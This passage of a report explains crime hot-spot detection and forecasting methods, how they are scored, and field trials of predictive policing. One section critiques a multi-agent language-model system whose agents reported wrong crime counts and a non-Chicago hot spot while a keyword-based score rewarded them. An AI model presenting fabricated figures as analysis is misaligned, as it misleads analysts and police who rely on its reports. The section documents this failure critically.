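| 50 | 75 | 1.5 | 7.6 |

The second window ranks highest because the first has the highest relative risk but only eight burglaries, and the third has many burglaries but a modest excess.

The program then runs a Monte Carlo test, which compares the real map with many random ones. It scatters 200 burglaries over the map at random, in proportion to the number of homes, scans that map with every window, and records only the highest LLR. It does this 999 times. If 20 of the random maps have a highest LLR of 8.5 or more, the real map ranks 21st out of 1,000, and the probability is 0.021.

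The Monte Carlo test accounts for multiple testing because the program searches every random map as thoroughly as the real one. If an analyst had picked this window in advance, the probability of 25 or more burglaries there would be about 1 in 38,000. A Bonferroni correction for 10,000 windows would raise that to about 0.26, which is not significant. This overcorrects, because most of the windows overlap heavily and so amount to far fewer than 10,000 independent tests. The Monte Carlo test does not overcorrect in this way because the random maps have the same overlaps.

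As with Gi* and the other earlier tests, a significant result means only that the risk is uneven. The winning window shows roughly where the risk is highest, but its edge is less reliable. On a commercial street one kilometre long and 50 metres wide, the smallest circle that covers the whole street is 94% other land. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis*, the Chicago study, notes this problem with circular windows and cites variants that search for irregular shapes. These variants try many more windows, so the random maps also produce higher scores, and a real cluster has to be stronger to stand out.

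SaTScan can also search across time, so that each window covers a place and a period. An analyst can run it every week to look for ongoing clusters, such as a new run of burglaries on one estate.

### Clusters of any shape

Density-based clustering methods do not use windows. The best known is DBSCAN, which Martin Ester and colleagues published in 1996. The analyst sets a radius and a minimum number of incidents, such as 100 metres and 20 incidents. Any incident with at least 20 incidents within 100 metres, counting itself, is then a core point. The program links core points that lie within 100 metres of each other into chains, adds other incidents within 100 metres of a core point, and labels the rest as noise. Because clusters are built from chains, they can have irregular shapes, such as one that follows a street around a corner.

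DBSCAN uses one standard of density for the whole city. With settings strict enough to pick out individual clusters in a crowded centre, it will miss a cluster at a suburban shopping parade, and with looser settings it can merge the entire centre into one cluster.

Vladimir Estivill-Castro and Ickjai Lee's *Data Mining Techniques for Autonomous Exploration of Large Volumes of Geo-referenced Crime Data* (2001) uses boundary-based clustering, which looks for places where the density of incidents changes sharply. The program connects each incident to its natural neighbours in a network of triangles. Connections are short inside a cluster and long outside it, so incidents on the boundary have both short and long ones. The program removes connections that are unusually long for their surroundings, and the incidents that remain connected form the clusters. Because it compares each connection with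 others nearby, it can find a dense cluster downtown and a looser one in the suburbs on the same map, and the analyst does not have to set a radius.

The 2025 Chicago study solves the same problem by adjusting the distances between incidents. It estimates the density of crime at each incident with KDE, then converts the density into a factor between 0 and 2, with 1 representing average density. It multiplies the real distance between two incidents by the average of their factors, which stretches distances in the busiest areas and shrinks them in quieter ones. For example, two incidents 100 metres apart count as 160 metres apart if they are downtown and both have a factor of 1.6, but as 70 metres apart if they are in the suburbs and both have a factor of 0.7. DBSCAN then runs on the adjusted distances.

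The study applied the adjusted method to 3.2 million serious crimes that Chicago police recorded from 2001 to 2022. It found eight hot spots containing about 30% of the incidents and classed the other 70% as outliers. The unadjusted method roughly matched only three of the eight and found a small part of a fourth, so the adjustment added several hot spots in less dense parts of the city.

The study had no known answer to check these hot spots against. It measured how far the two methods agreed, but not whether the extra hot spots could have arisen by chance. Parks, cemeteries and Midway airport also left gaps in some clusters. Because the full dataset required too much computation, the study clustered a sample and then added every other incident within ten metres of a clustered one. That distance is much finer than the precision of the location data, because the city shifts each location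 at random within its block.

Combining offences also affects what a hot spot means. The largest cluster, around the downtown Loop, had 8% of all incidents. Theft made up 80% of the incidents there, compared with 48% outside the clusters. The Loop cluster had 114 homicides in 22 years, while another cluster with just over half as many incidents had 857. A commander worried about violence would want a separate search for each offence.

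### Linking crime to other features of the map

Estivill-Castro and Lee wanted their software to suggest explanations for crime clusters as well as find them. It draws a polygon around each cluster of points and can then check where the polygons overlap other map layers, such as parks or schools.

To describe the overlaps, they adapted association rules, which retailers use to find products that customers buy together. A shop might find that 60% of customers who buy pasta also buy sauce. Estivill-Castro and Lee replaced customers with land. For a rule that links crime clusters X to a feature Y, they defined two measures:

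- Clustered support is the area where X and Y overlap, divided by the area of the whole study region.
- Clustered confidence is the area where X and Y overlap, divided by the area of X.

Confidence is misleading by itself because it depends on how much land a feature covers. In an invented region of 100 square kilometres, burglary clusters cover 10 square kilometres, land near parks covers 50, and land near schools covers 10. If 8 square kilometres of the clusters are near parks and 1.6 are near schools, the confidence is 80% for parks and 16% for schools. Clusters placed at random would have a confidence of about 50% for parks and 10% for schools, so both overlaps are 1.6 times what would be expected by chance, even though the confidence is much higher for parks. Analysts call this ratio the lift.

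Estivill-Castro and Lee applied their method to crimes recorded in Queensland in 1997 and found that property crime was associated more strongly with some features than others among reserves, parks and schools. Most of this difference came from how much land each feature covers. Dividing each confidence in their results by the share of the region that the feature covers gives a lift of about 1.6 for reserves and parks and 1.7 for schools.

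Even a lift of 1.6 may arise when parks have no effect on crime. Suppose that only 60% of a region is built up, and that crime clusters and parks occur only there. If they are scattered independently within the built-up part, the lift is 1/0.6, or about 1.7. An analyst could check for this by limiting the study region to built-up land, moving the clusters around it at random many times, and counting how often they overlap the parks at least as much as the real clusters do.

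The paper also includes a small worked example with 16 cells. A rule's confidence in this example is the share of cells with one feature that also have another. The paper gives one rule a confidence of 100%, but the printed table appears to show the second feature in only three of the six cells that have the first, which would make it 50%. The error may be in the table or in the rule, and it does not affect the Queensland results.

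Searching for rules brings back the multiple-testing problem. With 20 layers there are 380 possible rules linking one layer to another, and many more if the program also separates months or types of crime. Support, confidence and lift describe a rule but don't test whether chance could explain it. A long list of these rules is best used as a source of ideas to test on another year's data.

### Language models that analyse crime data

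All of these programs search in a way their designers fixed in advance. Since about 2023, researchers have also built spatial analysis agents, language models that can plan an analysis, write and run code or use mapping tools, and decide what to do next. An analyst could ask such an agent a question in ordinary English and let it choose the data, method and settings.

*AutoGen-Driven Multi-Agent Framework for Iterative Crime Data Analysis and Prediction* (Fatima, Zubair and colleagues, 2025) describes three AI agents that worked on Chicago's public crime data. One analysed the data, one criticised the analysis, and one predicted future hot spots. All three ran on Llama 2, a small open model, and went through 100 rounds of discussion. The analyst's score rose from 0.07 to 0.94, which the researchers took as evidence that the agents improved by working together.

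Agents earned points for using words such as "crime", "hotspot" and "predict", and lost points for repeating themselves, so the score did not measure accuracy. They also received a bonus of 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.05 × round)), which grows each round whatever the agent writes. By round 100 the bonus is 0.497, more than half of the analyst's final score.

The printed answers contain serious errors. In round 50 the agents gave 576 homicides for 2016, but the yearly table in the 2025 Chicago study, which uses the same public data, lists 790. None of their six yearly homicide figures matches that table. They also called 2013, with 121,774 crimes, the highest year, although the same list shows 143,591 for 2017. The predictor included Parkdale, a Toronto neighbourhood, among Chicago's future hot spots. The model seems to have been producing plausible text instead of counting records. Fatima and colleagues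 acknowledge that they never compared the predictions with what happened later.

Their data preparation could also create a false hot spot. They gave every incident without coordinates the dataset's average latitude and longitude, which puts all such incidents at a single point near the middle of the city, and then ran DBSCAN on the coordinates. If even a small part of the incomplete entries in the Chicago data lacked coordinates, DBSCAN would find a dense cluster at that point, even if no crime had happened there.

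Newer systems use stronger models and real analysis tools. *NORA* (2026) describes an agent that carries out spatial research from start to finish. In one case study, it compared seven methods for predicting crime in Atlanta's census tracts to see whether the choice of method affects fairness between groups as well as accuracy. The agent collected tract boundaries and census data itself but could not access the police department's crime data. It reported the gap instead of inventing data, and a researcher supplied the file. When a software library failed, the agent replaced one of the planned methods, a neural network, with a tree-based model. Both responses were sensible, and Fatima and colleagues' system lacked the first. The case study evaluates the seven prediction methods but does not compare the agent's choices with those of an experienced crime analyst.

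*UrbanTrace* (2026) focuses on finding and combining datasets. One of its test tasks is to map the New York districts where low school performance and high crime overlap. The researchers tested whether the agents recommended suitable datasets and spatial operations. They ran the dataset test with two models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 mini, to check that the results did not depend on a single model. Even a correct overlap map has the same weakness as the Queensland rules, because two common features would overlap in some places by chance.

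### How often agents get the map right

Benchmarks with known answers give a better idea of reliability, although the main ones use general mapping tasks, not crime. *GeoAnalystBench* (2025) includes one task close to crime analysis, finding hot spots of road crashes. A language model's plan had much the same steps as an expert's: select the crashes, match them to roads, and run a hot-spot test. The expert's plan named specific ArcGIS tools and was ready to run, while the model's described the steps only in general terms. Two analyses with the same steps can still differ in settings such as the neighbourhood distance, which earlier examples showed can decide where the hot spots are.

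In *GISAgentBench*, Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six models as agents on 349 tasks adapted from questions on a forum for mapping professionals. Each agent had the same 128 tools and up to 50 steps, and its output file had to match a reference answer within a small tolerance. Three experts checked the reference solutions. The best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 32.7% of the tasks. Spatial pattern analysis, which includes clustering, was the hardest category on average, and the best agents solved 12 of its 52 tasks.

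The strict scoring somewhat understates the agents' ability, because many wrong outputs were close to right. The best agent averaged 0.66 out of 1 on a separate measure of closeness. Some tasks that every model failed may also be faulty. Pothuri and colleagues ran the tests in July 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so success rates are probably higher now.

The kinds of error agents make are likely to change less than the exact percentages. Bad commands were a minor cause of failure. In 28% of the failed runs that the researchers analysed, the agent left out a needed step, and in 18% it did the right steps in the wrong order. Across the six models, agents solved only 22% of tasks where datasets used different coordinate systems. If crime locations are in degrees and the program treats them as metres, a 250-metre neighbourhood covers the whole city, and every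 cell gets the same score without any error message. An analyst who sees only the finished map may have no way to notice a less obvious mistake.

Developers can use known answers to improve methods as well as to grade them. Lou, Luo and Meng (2026), in *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms*, had language models repeatedly rewrite a program that divides a map into regions, keeping the versions that came closest to the true regions on synthetic maps. They then tested the final program, unchanged, on 11 real datasets about climate, health, water and politics, where it did better than the original program and four established methods. Like the blind cancer comparison, the study used synthetic maps whose clusters were known in advance. It did not use crime data, but an agency could test a crime-mapping agent similarly by planting artificial hot spots in random maps and counting how many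 it finds and how many false ones it reports.

### Bad data and AI

The warning from Openshaw and colleagues about bad data is now partly out of date. In *On AI and Analyzing Crime Data*, the crime analyst Jeff Asher describes an online collection of FBI statistics that showed 486 murders in 2017 in Roodhouse, Illinois, a town of 1,500 people. Asher gave the AI model Claude the FBI's original file, which is hard to read without programming, and a scanned manual from 1990 that explains its format. Claude converted the file into a table, which also showed the 486 murders, all in November. The online collection had copied the FBI's file correctly, and the mistake came from an earlier step.

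Asher already suspected the number and used Claude to trace it. Asher also uses programs built by Claude to collect shooting data from 30 agencies and detect missing datasets, but considers expert knowledge essential for catching the AI's mistakes and for recognising when an apparent fall in crime is really a fall in reporting.

Impossible numbers and missing files are the easiest bad data to find because the problem is visible in the data themselves. If a drugs squad spends a busy fortnight on one street, its records will have valid dates, accurate locations and correct offence codes. Software could recognise the cluster of records as police activity only if it also had data on where the officers had been.

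## How are past incidents turned into a forecast?

The simplest way to forecast crime is to assume that next month's crimes will happen where last month's did. This works fairly well because many high-crime places stay that way for years. More elaborate methods give extra weight to recent incidents, or add information about the places themselves, such as whether they have bars or bus stops.

### Near repeats

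After a burglary, the same house and the houses around it are at higher risk of burglary for a while. Criminologists call these later burglaries near repeats. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2011), in *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime*, measured the time between burglaries less than 200 metres apart in the San Fernando Valley, part of Los Angeles. Gaps of a few days were much more common than they would be if burglaries happened at random at a steady rate.

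Analysts check for near repeats with the Knox test, which epidemiologists have used since 1964 to look for infectious disease. The analyst picks a distance and a time, such as 200 metres and seven days, and the software counts the pairs of incidents that fall within both limits. It then shuffles the dates among the incidents many times, keeping the locations fixed, and recounts the pairs after each shuffle.

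Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries in a year, and 2,000 pairs of them are less than 200 metres apart. About 4% of random pairs of dates in a year are within a week of each other, so the shuffled maps will average about 80 pairs that are close in both distance and time. If the real map has 120, the Knox ratio is 1.5, and if none of 999 shuffles reaches 120, the p-value is 0.001. A street that is always dangerous has many close pairs in both the real and shuffled maps, so it does not raise the ratio by itself.

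*Detecting hot spots and repeats* reviews several weaknesses of the test. The analyst has to choose the distance and time limits, and the manual for a free near-repeat calculator suggests starting with ten distance bands and 12 or 13 time bands, then experimenting. Ten distance bands and 12 time bands make 120 tests, of which about six would come out positive by chance at the 5% level. Public British data can't be used for the test because they give only the month of each crime.

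### Risky places or risky weeks?

Researchers have two explanations for repeat burglaries. Under the "flag" explanation, some homes are always easier or more tempting targets, and a burglary only reveals this. Under the "boost" explanation, the burglary itself raises the risk, for instance because the burglar now knows the layout and comes back. Both probably contribute.

Lasting differences in risk between homes (the "flag" explanation) can produce many repeat burglaries on their own. Suppose half the homes in a town have a 1% chance of a burglary each year, the other half have a 5% chance, and no burglary affects the chance of another. Five in six of the homes burgled this year will be higher-risk homes, so the burgled homes' average chance next year is 4.3%, compared with 3.0% for the homes that weren't burgled.

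Timing helps separate the explanations because a permanent difference between homes affects risk as much next year as next week, while a boost fades. The Knox test detects this fading, but temporary local conditions can produce the same pattern. In a student district where burglaries happen only in term time, pairs of nearby burglaries will be closer in date than random pairs, even if no burglary there led to another.

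If an incident temporarily raises the risk of another, police have reason to watch the street this week, whereas better locks or a gate across the back alley would suit a house that is always vulnerable. The distinction also determines how quickly a forecaster should discount old incidents.

### Crimes with aftershocks

Mohler and colleagues borrowed a model that seismologists use for earthquakes, in which each earthquake temporarily raises the chance of others nearby. Statisticians call this a self-exciting point process. The expected rate of burglary at time t and location (x, y) is

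$$\lambda(t,x,y)=\nu(t)\,\mu(x,y)+\sum_{k:\,t_k<t} g(t-t_k,\;x-x_k,\;y-y_k)$$

The first part is the background rate. It combines μ, the lasting risk of the place, with ν, which raises or lowers risk across the whole area with the season or the day of the week. The sum adds a contribution g from every past burglary k, and g shrinks with time and distance.

Estimating the two parts is awkward. Nobody knows which burglaries were aftershocks, so the software has to work that out while it estimates the rates. Mohler and colleagues used a loop called stochastic declustering:

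1. Start with a guess, for each burglary, of the probability that it was a background event and the probability that each earlier burglary triggered it. These add up to 1.
2. Use the probabilities to split the burglaries at random into background events and aftershocks.
3. Smooth the background events with KDE to estimate μ and ν. Smooth the gaps in time and distance between aftershocks and their triggers to estimate g.
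4. Recalculate the probabilities from the new estimates, and repeat until they settle.

They ran this on 5,376 burglaries from 2004 and 2005. After 75 rounds, the software classed 706 of them, or 13%, as aftershocks, and about 63% of those were at the same house as the trigger. The extra risk reached 50 to 100 metres from the first house and spread further along streets than in other directions. It was highest in the first day or two, when the same burglar had probably broken into several neighbouring houses.

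So the model attributes 87% of these burglaries to the background rate. Even the 13% it counts as aftershocks of earlier burglaries may be too high, because the model lets the background rate change over time only for the whole area at once. It would therefore count a temporary rise in burglaries on one estate as a series of aftershocks. Reinhart and Greenhouse (2017) similarly argue in *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates* that models without features of places tend to confuse the effects of those features with those of near repeats.

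### One cell, worked through

For a field test, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, simplified the model so that it gives one rate for each 150-metre cell:

$$\lambda_n(t)=\mu_n+\sum_{t_i<t}\theta\omega e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}$$

Here μₙ is the cell's background rate, and the sum covers past incidents in that cell. Each incident raises the rate by θω at first, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. Each incident directly triggers θ more on average, and θ has to be below 1, or the chain of triggered incidents might never die out.

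For example, a cell might have a background rate of 0.1 incidents a day, where each incident adds 0.03 to the rate and the addition decays at 0.1 a day. Suppose incidents occurred there 2 and 10 days ago.

1. The incident 2 days ago now adds 0.03 × e^(−0.2) = 0.0246.
2. The incident 10 days ago adds 0.03 × e^(−1) = 0.0110.
3. Today's rate is 0.1 + 0.0246 + 0.0110 = 0.1356, or about 0.136.

That is about a 13% chance of at least one incident today. The two recent incidents have raised the rate by a third, and their effect halves every seven days.

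The software estimates the parameters in this version by splitting each incident into background and aftershock shares. With the same numbers, another incident today would count as 74% background (0.1 ÷ 0.1356), 18% an aftershock of the incident 2 days ago and 8% an aftershock of the one 10 days ago. The software adds up a cell's background shares and divides by the number of days to get its μ. It divides the total of all the aftershock shares by the number of incidents to get θ, and it gets ω from the average gap between triggers and aftershocks. Then it recalculates the shares and repeats the process.

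Because of this simplification, a burglary just across a cell boundary adds nothing to a cell's forecast, so the model detects repeats within a cell but misses near repeats in neighboring cells.

### From rates to a patrol list

To turn rates into a patrol list, the software sorts the cells from highest to lowest and takes as many as officers can cover. Here is the worked cell, A, with two others that use the same settings:

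| Cell | Background rate | Past incidents | Rate today | Rate in a week, if nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 2 and 10 days ago | 0.136 | 0.118 |
| B | 0.12 | none recently | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 day ago | 0.077 | 0.063 |

With one patrol car, the police would go to A today and to B in a week. They would not go to C, even though it has had the most recent crime.

In the 2015 field test, the police database sent new reports to a server every hour. At four each morning, the software re-estimated the model from the previous 365 days of data and chose the 20 highest-ranked cells for each police division and shift. Commanders printed a map of these cells and handed it out at roll call. The conference slides *ASC 2017* (2017) note that the company PredPol sold this kind of model to police.

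The list of forecast cells changes slowly. In one Los Angeles division, on average, 97% of the cells on one day's list were also on the next day's, and 62% were on the list 30 days later. By comparison, 27% of the cells a human analyst chose were on the analyst's next list. The software mostly directed officers to places with a high background rate of crime.

*A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) describes Mohler's 2014 version of the model, in which other types of crime can raise the background rate for the crime that police want to predict. If those other crimes are minor offences that officers discover on patrol, the forecast also depends on where officers have been.

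### Scoring a forecast

The obvious score is the hit rate, the share of crimes that happen in the flagged cells. But anyone can get a hit rate of 100% by flagging the whole city. The Predictive Accuracy Index (PAI) corrects for this:

$$\mathrm{PAI}=\frac{n/N}{a/A}$$

Here n is the number of crimes in the flagged area, N is the number in the whole city, a is the size of the flagged area and A is the size of the city. If 2% of the area holds 20% of the crime, the PAI is 20 ÷ 2 = 10. Cells chosen at random would score about 1.

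The Prediction Efficiency Index (PEI) is n, the number of crimes in the forecast cells, divided by n*, the most crimes that any choice of cells with the same total area could have contained. If the forecast cells covered 2% of the city and contained 20% of the crime, the PEI is 0.8 if the best possible 2% contained 25% of the crime, but 0.25 if it contained 80%.

In their 2011 study, Mohler and colleagues flagged 10% of the cells each day, and those cells contained 660 of 2,627 burglaries, for a PAI of 2.5. The cells flagged by a "prospective" hot-spot map, which counted only burglaries from the previous eight weeks, contained 547, for a PAI of 2.1. They attributed the difference to the map's lack of a background rate. When they tuned the map for accuracy, the best window was 39 weeks, which made the map much more like a long-run average.

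Dulce, Ramirez and Riascos (2018), in *Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling*, tested the same model in part of Bogotá. When the model flagged 10% of the area, 59% of crimes fell inside it, compared with 46% for plain KDE. When they smoothed with a fixed bandwidth instead of letting the software re-estimate it in each round of fitting, the model's share fell to 48%, so most of its advantage came from re-estimating the bandwidth. The test covered only a few weeks.

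PAI scores from different places are hard to compare. The 2015 algorithm scored 85 in Maidstone, a police division of 393 square kilometres in Kent, and 3.5 in a Los Angeles division of 34 square kilometres. Maidstone has far more land where hardly any crime happens, so almost any sensible forecast would score well there. The maximum score also depends on the size of the flagged area. A forecast that flags 10% of a city cannot score above 10, while one that flags 1% can reach 100. *A Discussion of Current Crime Forecasting Indices* (White, Hunt and Green, 2023) recommends using these indices together with other measures.

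### Forecasting from features of places

Risk terrain modelling (RTM) predicts crime from a place's features instead of its past crime. The analyst lists features that might attract crime, such as bars, bus stops and vacant lots, and the software marks the grid cells close to each one. A regression estimates how much more crime the marked cells have and drops the features that add little to the prediction. If cells near a bar have twice as much crime as others and cells near a bus stop have 1.5 times as much, a cell near both gets a score of 3.

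This gives police and councils options besides patrols. It can also flag a cell with no recorded crime, although the regression weights still come from recorded crime elsewhere.

Forecasts from risk terrain modeling (RTM) tend to be weaker than those of some other methods. Wheeler (2020), in *Recent Papers on Hot Spots of Crime in Dallas*, points out that crime usually declines gradually with distance from, for example, a check-cashing store. Wheeler compared RTM with a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can learn such gradual effects. The random forest did much better than RTM, and so did simply assuming that future crime would match past crime.

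*From Data to Action* (Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana, 2026) compared eight methods in Newark, New Jersey, using 300-metre cells and monthly forecasts. These are its results for aggravated assault and homicide. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random cell and month with a crime than to a random cell and month without one, so guessing gets 0.5.

| Method | What it uses | AUC | PAI, top 10% flagged |
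|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average | The cell's crime over six months | 0.64 | 1.90 |
| RTM | Features of places | 0.77 | 2.84 |
| KDE | Past crime nearby, the moving average and the census tract | 0.80 | 3.17 |
| Short regression | Up to ten variables of any kind | 0.84 | 3.27 |
| XGBoost | All variables, in hundreds of decision trees | 0.85 | 3.74 |
| Explainable boosting machine | All variables, with a separate curve for each | 0.86 | 3.92 |

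The complex methods performed best, but the short regression came close on AUC, and an officer could check it by hand. When the threshold was low enough for the best method to catch half of the cells and months that had an assault or homicide, only about 30% of its warnings were correct.

### Neural networks

Deep-learning methods represent a city as a series of images, with each grid cell as a pixel. In *Deep Learning for Real Time Crime Forecasting*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) adapted an image-style network to forecast crime in Los Angeles. They had to smooth the data first because crimes are sparse.

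Albors Zumel, Tizzoni and Campedelli (2025), in *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting*, used a network that combines convolution, which lets each cell's forecast draw on its neighbours, with a long short-term memory (LSTM), which carries information from one map to the next. They trained it on data from Baltimore, Chicago, Los Angeles and Philadelphia from 2019 to 2023 to predict crime 12 hours ahead in cells of 0.2 square kilometres. Besides past crimes, it used census data and the number of people who visited each area.

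Forecasts this fine are difficult because crime is rare in any one cell. Baltimore has about 1,050 cells of that size, and at its 2019 crime rate an average cell has a crime in roughly one 12-hour period out of 20. A program that always predicted "no crime" would be right about 95% of the time. The researchers therefore measured recall, the share of actual crimes that the model predicted, and precision, the share of its predictions that came true.

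The network had the highest recall and precision in all four cities when it used all the data. It beat logistic regression, a random forest and an ordinary LSTM. Two weeks of history worked best for violent crime and two days for property crime. But the comparison did not include well-tuned KDE or the self-exciting model, so it does not show how much the network would help police who already use those methods.

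### The Portland contest

In 2016 the National Institute of Justice, the US government's research agency for criminal justice, announced a public contest called the *Real-Time Crime Forecasting Challenge*. Entrants received records of about 958,000 calls made to the police in Portland, Oregon, over five years. They had until the end of February 2017 to submit forecasts of burglary, street crime, car theft and all calls, for periods of one week to three months. Each forecast could flag no more than about 0.5% of the city, and the organisers scored it by PAI and PEI. The 62 entrants competed in separate divisions for students, small teams and large businesses, with 40 prizes in each.

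Amstat News (2018) reported that no single algorithm did well across all categories and periods. Among large businesses, two teams won nine prizes each. CodiLime won eight using KDE, according to the company's blog post *Crime forecasting*, with an automatic search choosing the settings for the age of incidents, the season and the spread of risk.

*Scalable high-resolution forecasting of sparse spatiotemporal events with kernel methods* (Flaxman, Chirico and colleagues, 2018) describes the model of one of the teams with nine wins. The team combined KDE maps from several past periods with a flexible statistical surface, and searched a huge number of settings. The full model beat KDE with standard settings in 18 of 20 forecasts, by an average of 0.16 in PEI. Removing the flexible surface lowered PEI by only 0.05 on average, so most of the gain came from tuning the KDE part. Rotating the grid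 or changing the shape of the cells added even less.

The type of crime mattered more than the method. For all calls, the best one-week PEI was almost 0.9, and the best over longer periods was 0.97. The mistakes were also small. In Flaxman and colleagues' one-month forecast, for example, one missed cell had 44 calls and a wrongly flagged one had 39. Scores for burglary were much lower, and longer periods barely helped. About 44% of the settings Flaxman and colleagues tried for the one-week burglary forecast caught none of the burglaries that the best possible forecast would have caught. Nine small teams tied for the best PEI in that category, probably because each caught the same small number of burglaries.

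After the contest, Lee, O and Eck (2020), in *A Theory-Driven Algorithm for Real-Time Crime Hot Spot Forecasting*, combined the flag and boost explanations in a forecast built in Excel. It finds places with consistently high crime, then uses the most recent crime counts. They reported high accuracy in Portland and Cincinnati. A spreadsheet that staff can inspect may be more useful to a police force than a small gain in PEI.

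### Recorded crime as the answer key

These studies score every forecast as if police data were complete and accurate. The Portland contest used calls to the police, and its burglary category included prowling, so a forecast could count as correct when a resident mistook a neighbour for a prowler. Mohler and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that all the crimes they forecast are under-reported. They compared the software and the analysts on the same records, which is fair only if neither benefits from the missing reports.

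Setting aside some records for testing does not solve this, because the test records come from the same reporting and patrol habits as the training records. In the earlier example, two districts had 100 burglaries each, but only 72 were recorded in one and 45 in the other. If the districts are the same size, a forecast that flags the one with 72 covers half the area and captures 62% of recorded burglaries, for a PAI of 1.23. It captures only 50% of actual burglaries, which gives a PAI of 1.

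The distortion is worse for discovered incidents. The same districts had equal numbers of people carrying cannabis, but police recorded 10 offences in one and 40 in the other, where patrols were more likely to find them. Flagging the heavily patrolled district gives a PAI of 1.6, even though the forecast is no better than choosing a district at random. If police responded by sending more officers there, next year's score would probably be higher.

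## Do forecasts find crime, and does acting on them reduce it?

Police forces hope that forecasting software will flag cells with more crime than those an analyst would have picked, and that patrols sent there will prevent some of it. Researchers have to test these hopes separately. Patrols may work in any busy place, in which case an ordinary map would do as well as the software. An accurate forecast prevents nothing if the officers who act on it don't deter anyone.

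### The model against the analyst

Patrols can distort a test of accuracy, because a forecast looks wrong if an officer scares off a burglar in a flagged cell. Mohler and colleagues therefore began their 2015 study with "silent" tests. In Kent, officers did not receive the forecasts. On 58 days in early 2013, the self-exciting model and a police analyst each chose 20 cells for every 12-hour shift in two divisions, Maidstone and Sevenoaks. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, officers received one of the two maps at random each day, and the researchers scored each method on the days when officers used the other.

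| Division | Crimes in the model's cells | Crimes in the analyst's cells |
|---|---|---|
| Maidstone | 60 of 615 (9.8%) | 42 of 615 (6.8%) |
| Sevenoaks | 39 of 576 (6.8%) | 23 of 576 (4.0%) |
| Southwest Los Angeles | 46 of 986 (4.7%) | 20 of 933 (2.1%) |

The model correctly predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap in Los Angeles, but it is a more plausible explanation in Maidstone, where a two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.06.

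The analysts were a fairly weak benchmark, though. Those in Los Angeles mostly placed cells around the past week's crimes, while the one in Kent spent three or four hours a day working out where known offenders lived and went. None of them did measurably better than a program that counted each cell's crimes over the previous seven days. In Southwest, that program correctly predicted 27 crimes and the analyst 20.

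The model used a year of data, but the silent tests did not compare it with a simple count of each cell's crimes over the same year. That count would have been a stronger comparison and almost as easy to produce. Mohler and colleagues do cite earlier studies, on historical data, in which statistical models beat long-run maps. But *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) compared ten ways of forecasting serious violence in Pittsburgh and found that a plain 12-month average was the most accurate when each method flagged 3% of the city. Much of the model's lead over the analysts may therefore have come from using a longer period of data.

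Of the 2015 study's seven authors, five held stock in PredPol, which sold the model, and two of those had co-founded the company. The other two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. The paper discloses all this. A financial interest could hardly affect a count of crimes inside cells that the researchers fixed in advance. It could more easily affect the choice of what to compare the model with and, in the patrol trial described below, the choice of statistical analysis.

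### Right less than 1% of the time

PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), from the news site The Markup, examined 23,631 of the company's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, from February to December 2018. Each forecast named a type of crime and a place. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of that type later reported to the police, a success rate below 0.5%.

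The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) excludes every forecast cell that an officer had visited, because a lack of reported crime there could mean either a bad forecast or a successful patrol. This required records of where officers went, and only Plainfield supplied them for a long enough period, so the result covers one city. Excluding the visited cells may also have lowered the measured accuracy, if officers tended to visit the flagged cells that they too thought risky.

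A success rate this low can coexist with a high PAI. The model's PAI of 85 in Maidstone is the best in the 2015 study, yet nearly all of its forecasts there were wrong:

1. The model flagged 40 cells a day for 58 days, which makes 2,320 forecasts.
2. Those cells had 60 crimes, so at most 2.6% of the forecasts came true.
3. Maidstone has about 17,500 cells of that size and had about 5.3 crimes per shift, so an average cell had a 0.03% chance of a crime in any shift.
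4. Dividing 2.6% by 0.03% gives about 85.

The PAI compares a forecast with a random choice of cells, while the success rate also depends on how rare the crime is, so we can't tell from the Plainfield figure alone whether the software beat a random choice. In a city with 700 cells, two shifts a day and one burglary a day, a random cell has a 0.07% chance of a burglary in a shift, and a success rate of 0.4% would mean a PAI of 5.6. With four burglaries a day, the same success rate would mean a PAI of only 1.4.

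The success rate matters more for planning patrols. At Maidstone's 2.6%, officers would have to visit about 39 flagged cells to reach one where a crime was going to happen. If they stayed 20 minutes in each, the average in the Los Angeles trial, preventing one crime would take 13 hours of patrol, assuming their presence in the right cell always prevented it. At Plainfield's rate, it would take at least 236 visits and 79 hours. Patrols may also deter crime on the surrounding blocks, which would reduce the hours needed per crime prevented.

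### Four trials with patrols

Researchers have run four controlled trials in American cities in which officers acted on forecasts. The trials differ most in what the forecast patrols were compared with.

| City | Crimes | Comparison | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Burglary, car theft, theft from vehicles | Patrols in cells chosen by an analyst | 3 divisions, 510 days |
| Shreveport, Louisiana | Burglary, theft, vehicle theft | Extra operations at clusters on an ordinary crime map | 6 districts, 7 months |
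| Philadelphia | Property crime, then violent crime | Ordinary policing | 20 districts, 3 months for each |
| Pittsburgh | Serious violent crime | Forecast hot spots without the extra patrols | 12 months |

Only the Los Angeles and Shreveport experiments can show whether a forecast improves on an ordinary map. The Philadelphia and Pittsburgh experiments tested whether extra patrols in forecast cells worked better than no extra patrols, and patrols guided by a decent hand-drawn map might have produced the same result.

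**Los Angeles.** Each day a random draw gave a whole division either the model's map or the analyst's. The two looked alike, and neither officers nor commanders knew which they had. Officers visited the flagged cells whenever they had no calls to answer. Mohler and colleagues then compared each day's crimes with the number of minutes officers had spent in flagged cells:

crimes in a day = μ + β × minutes of patrol

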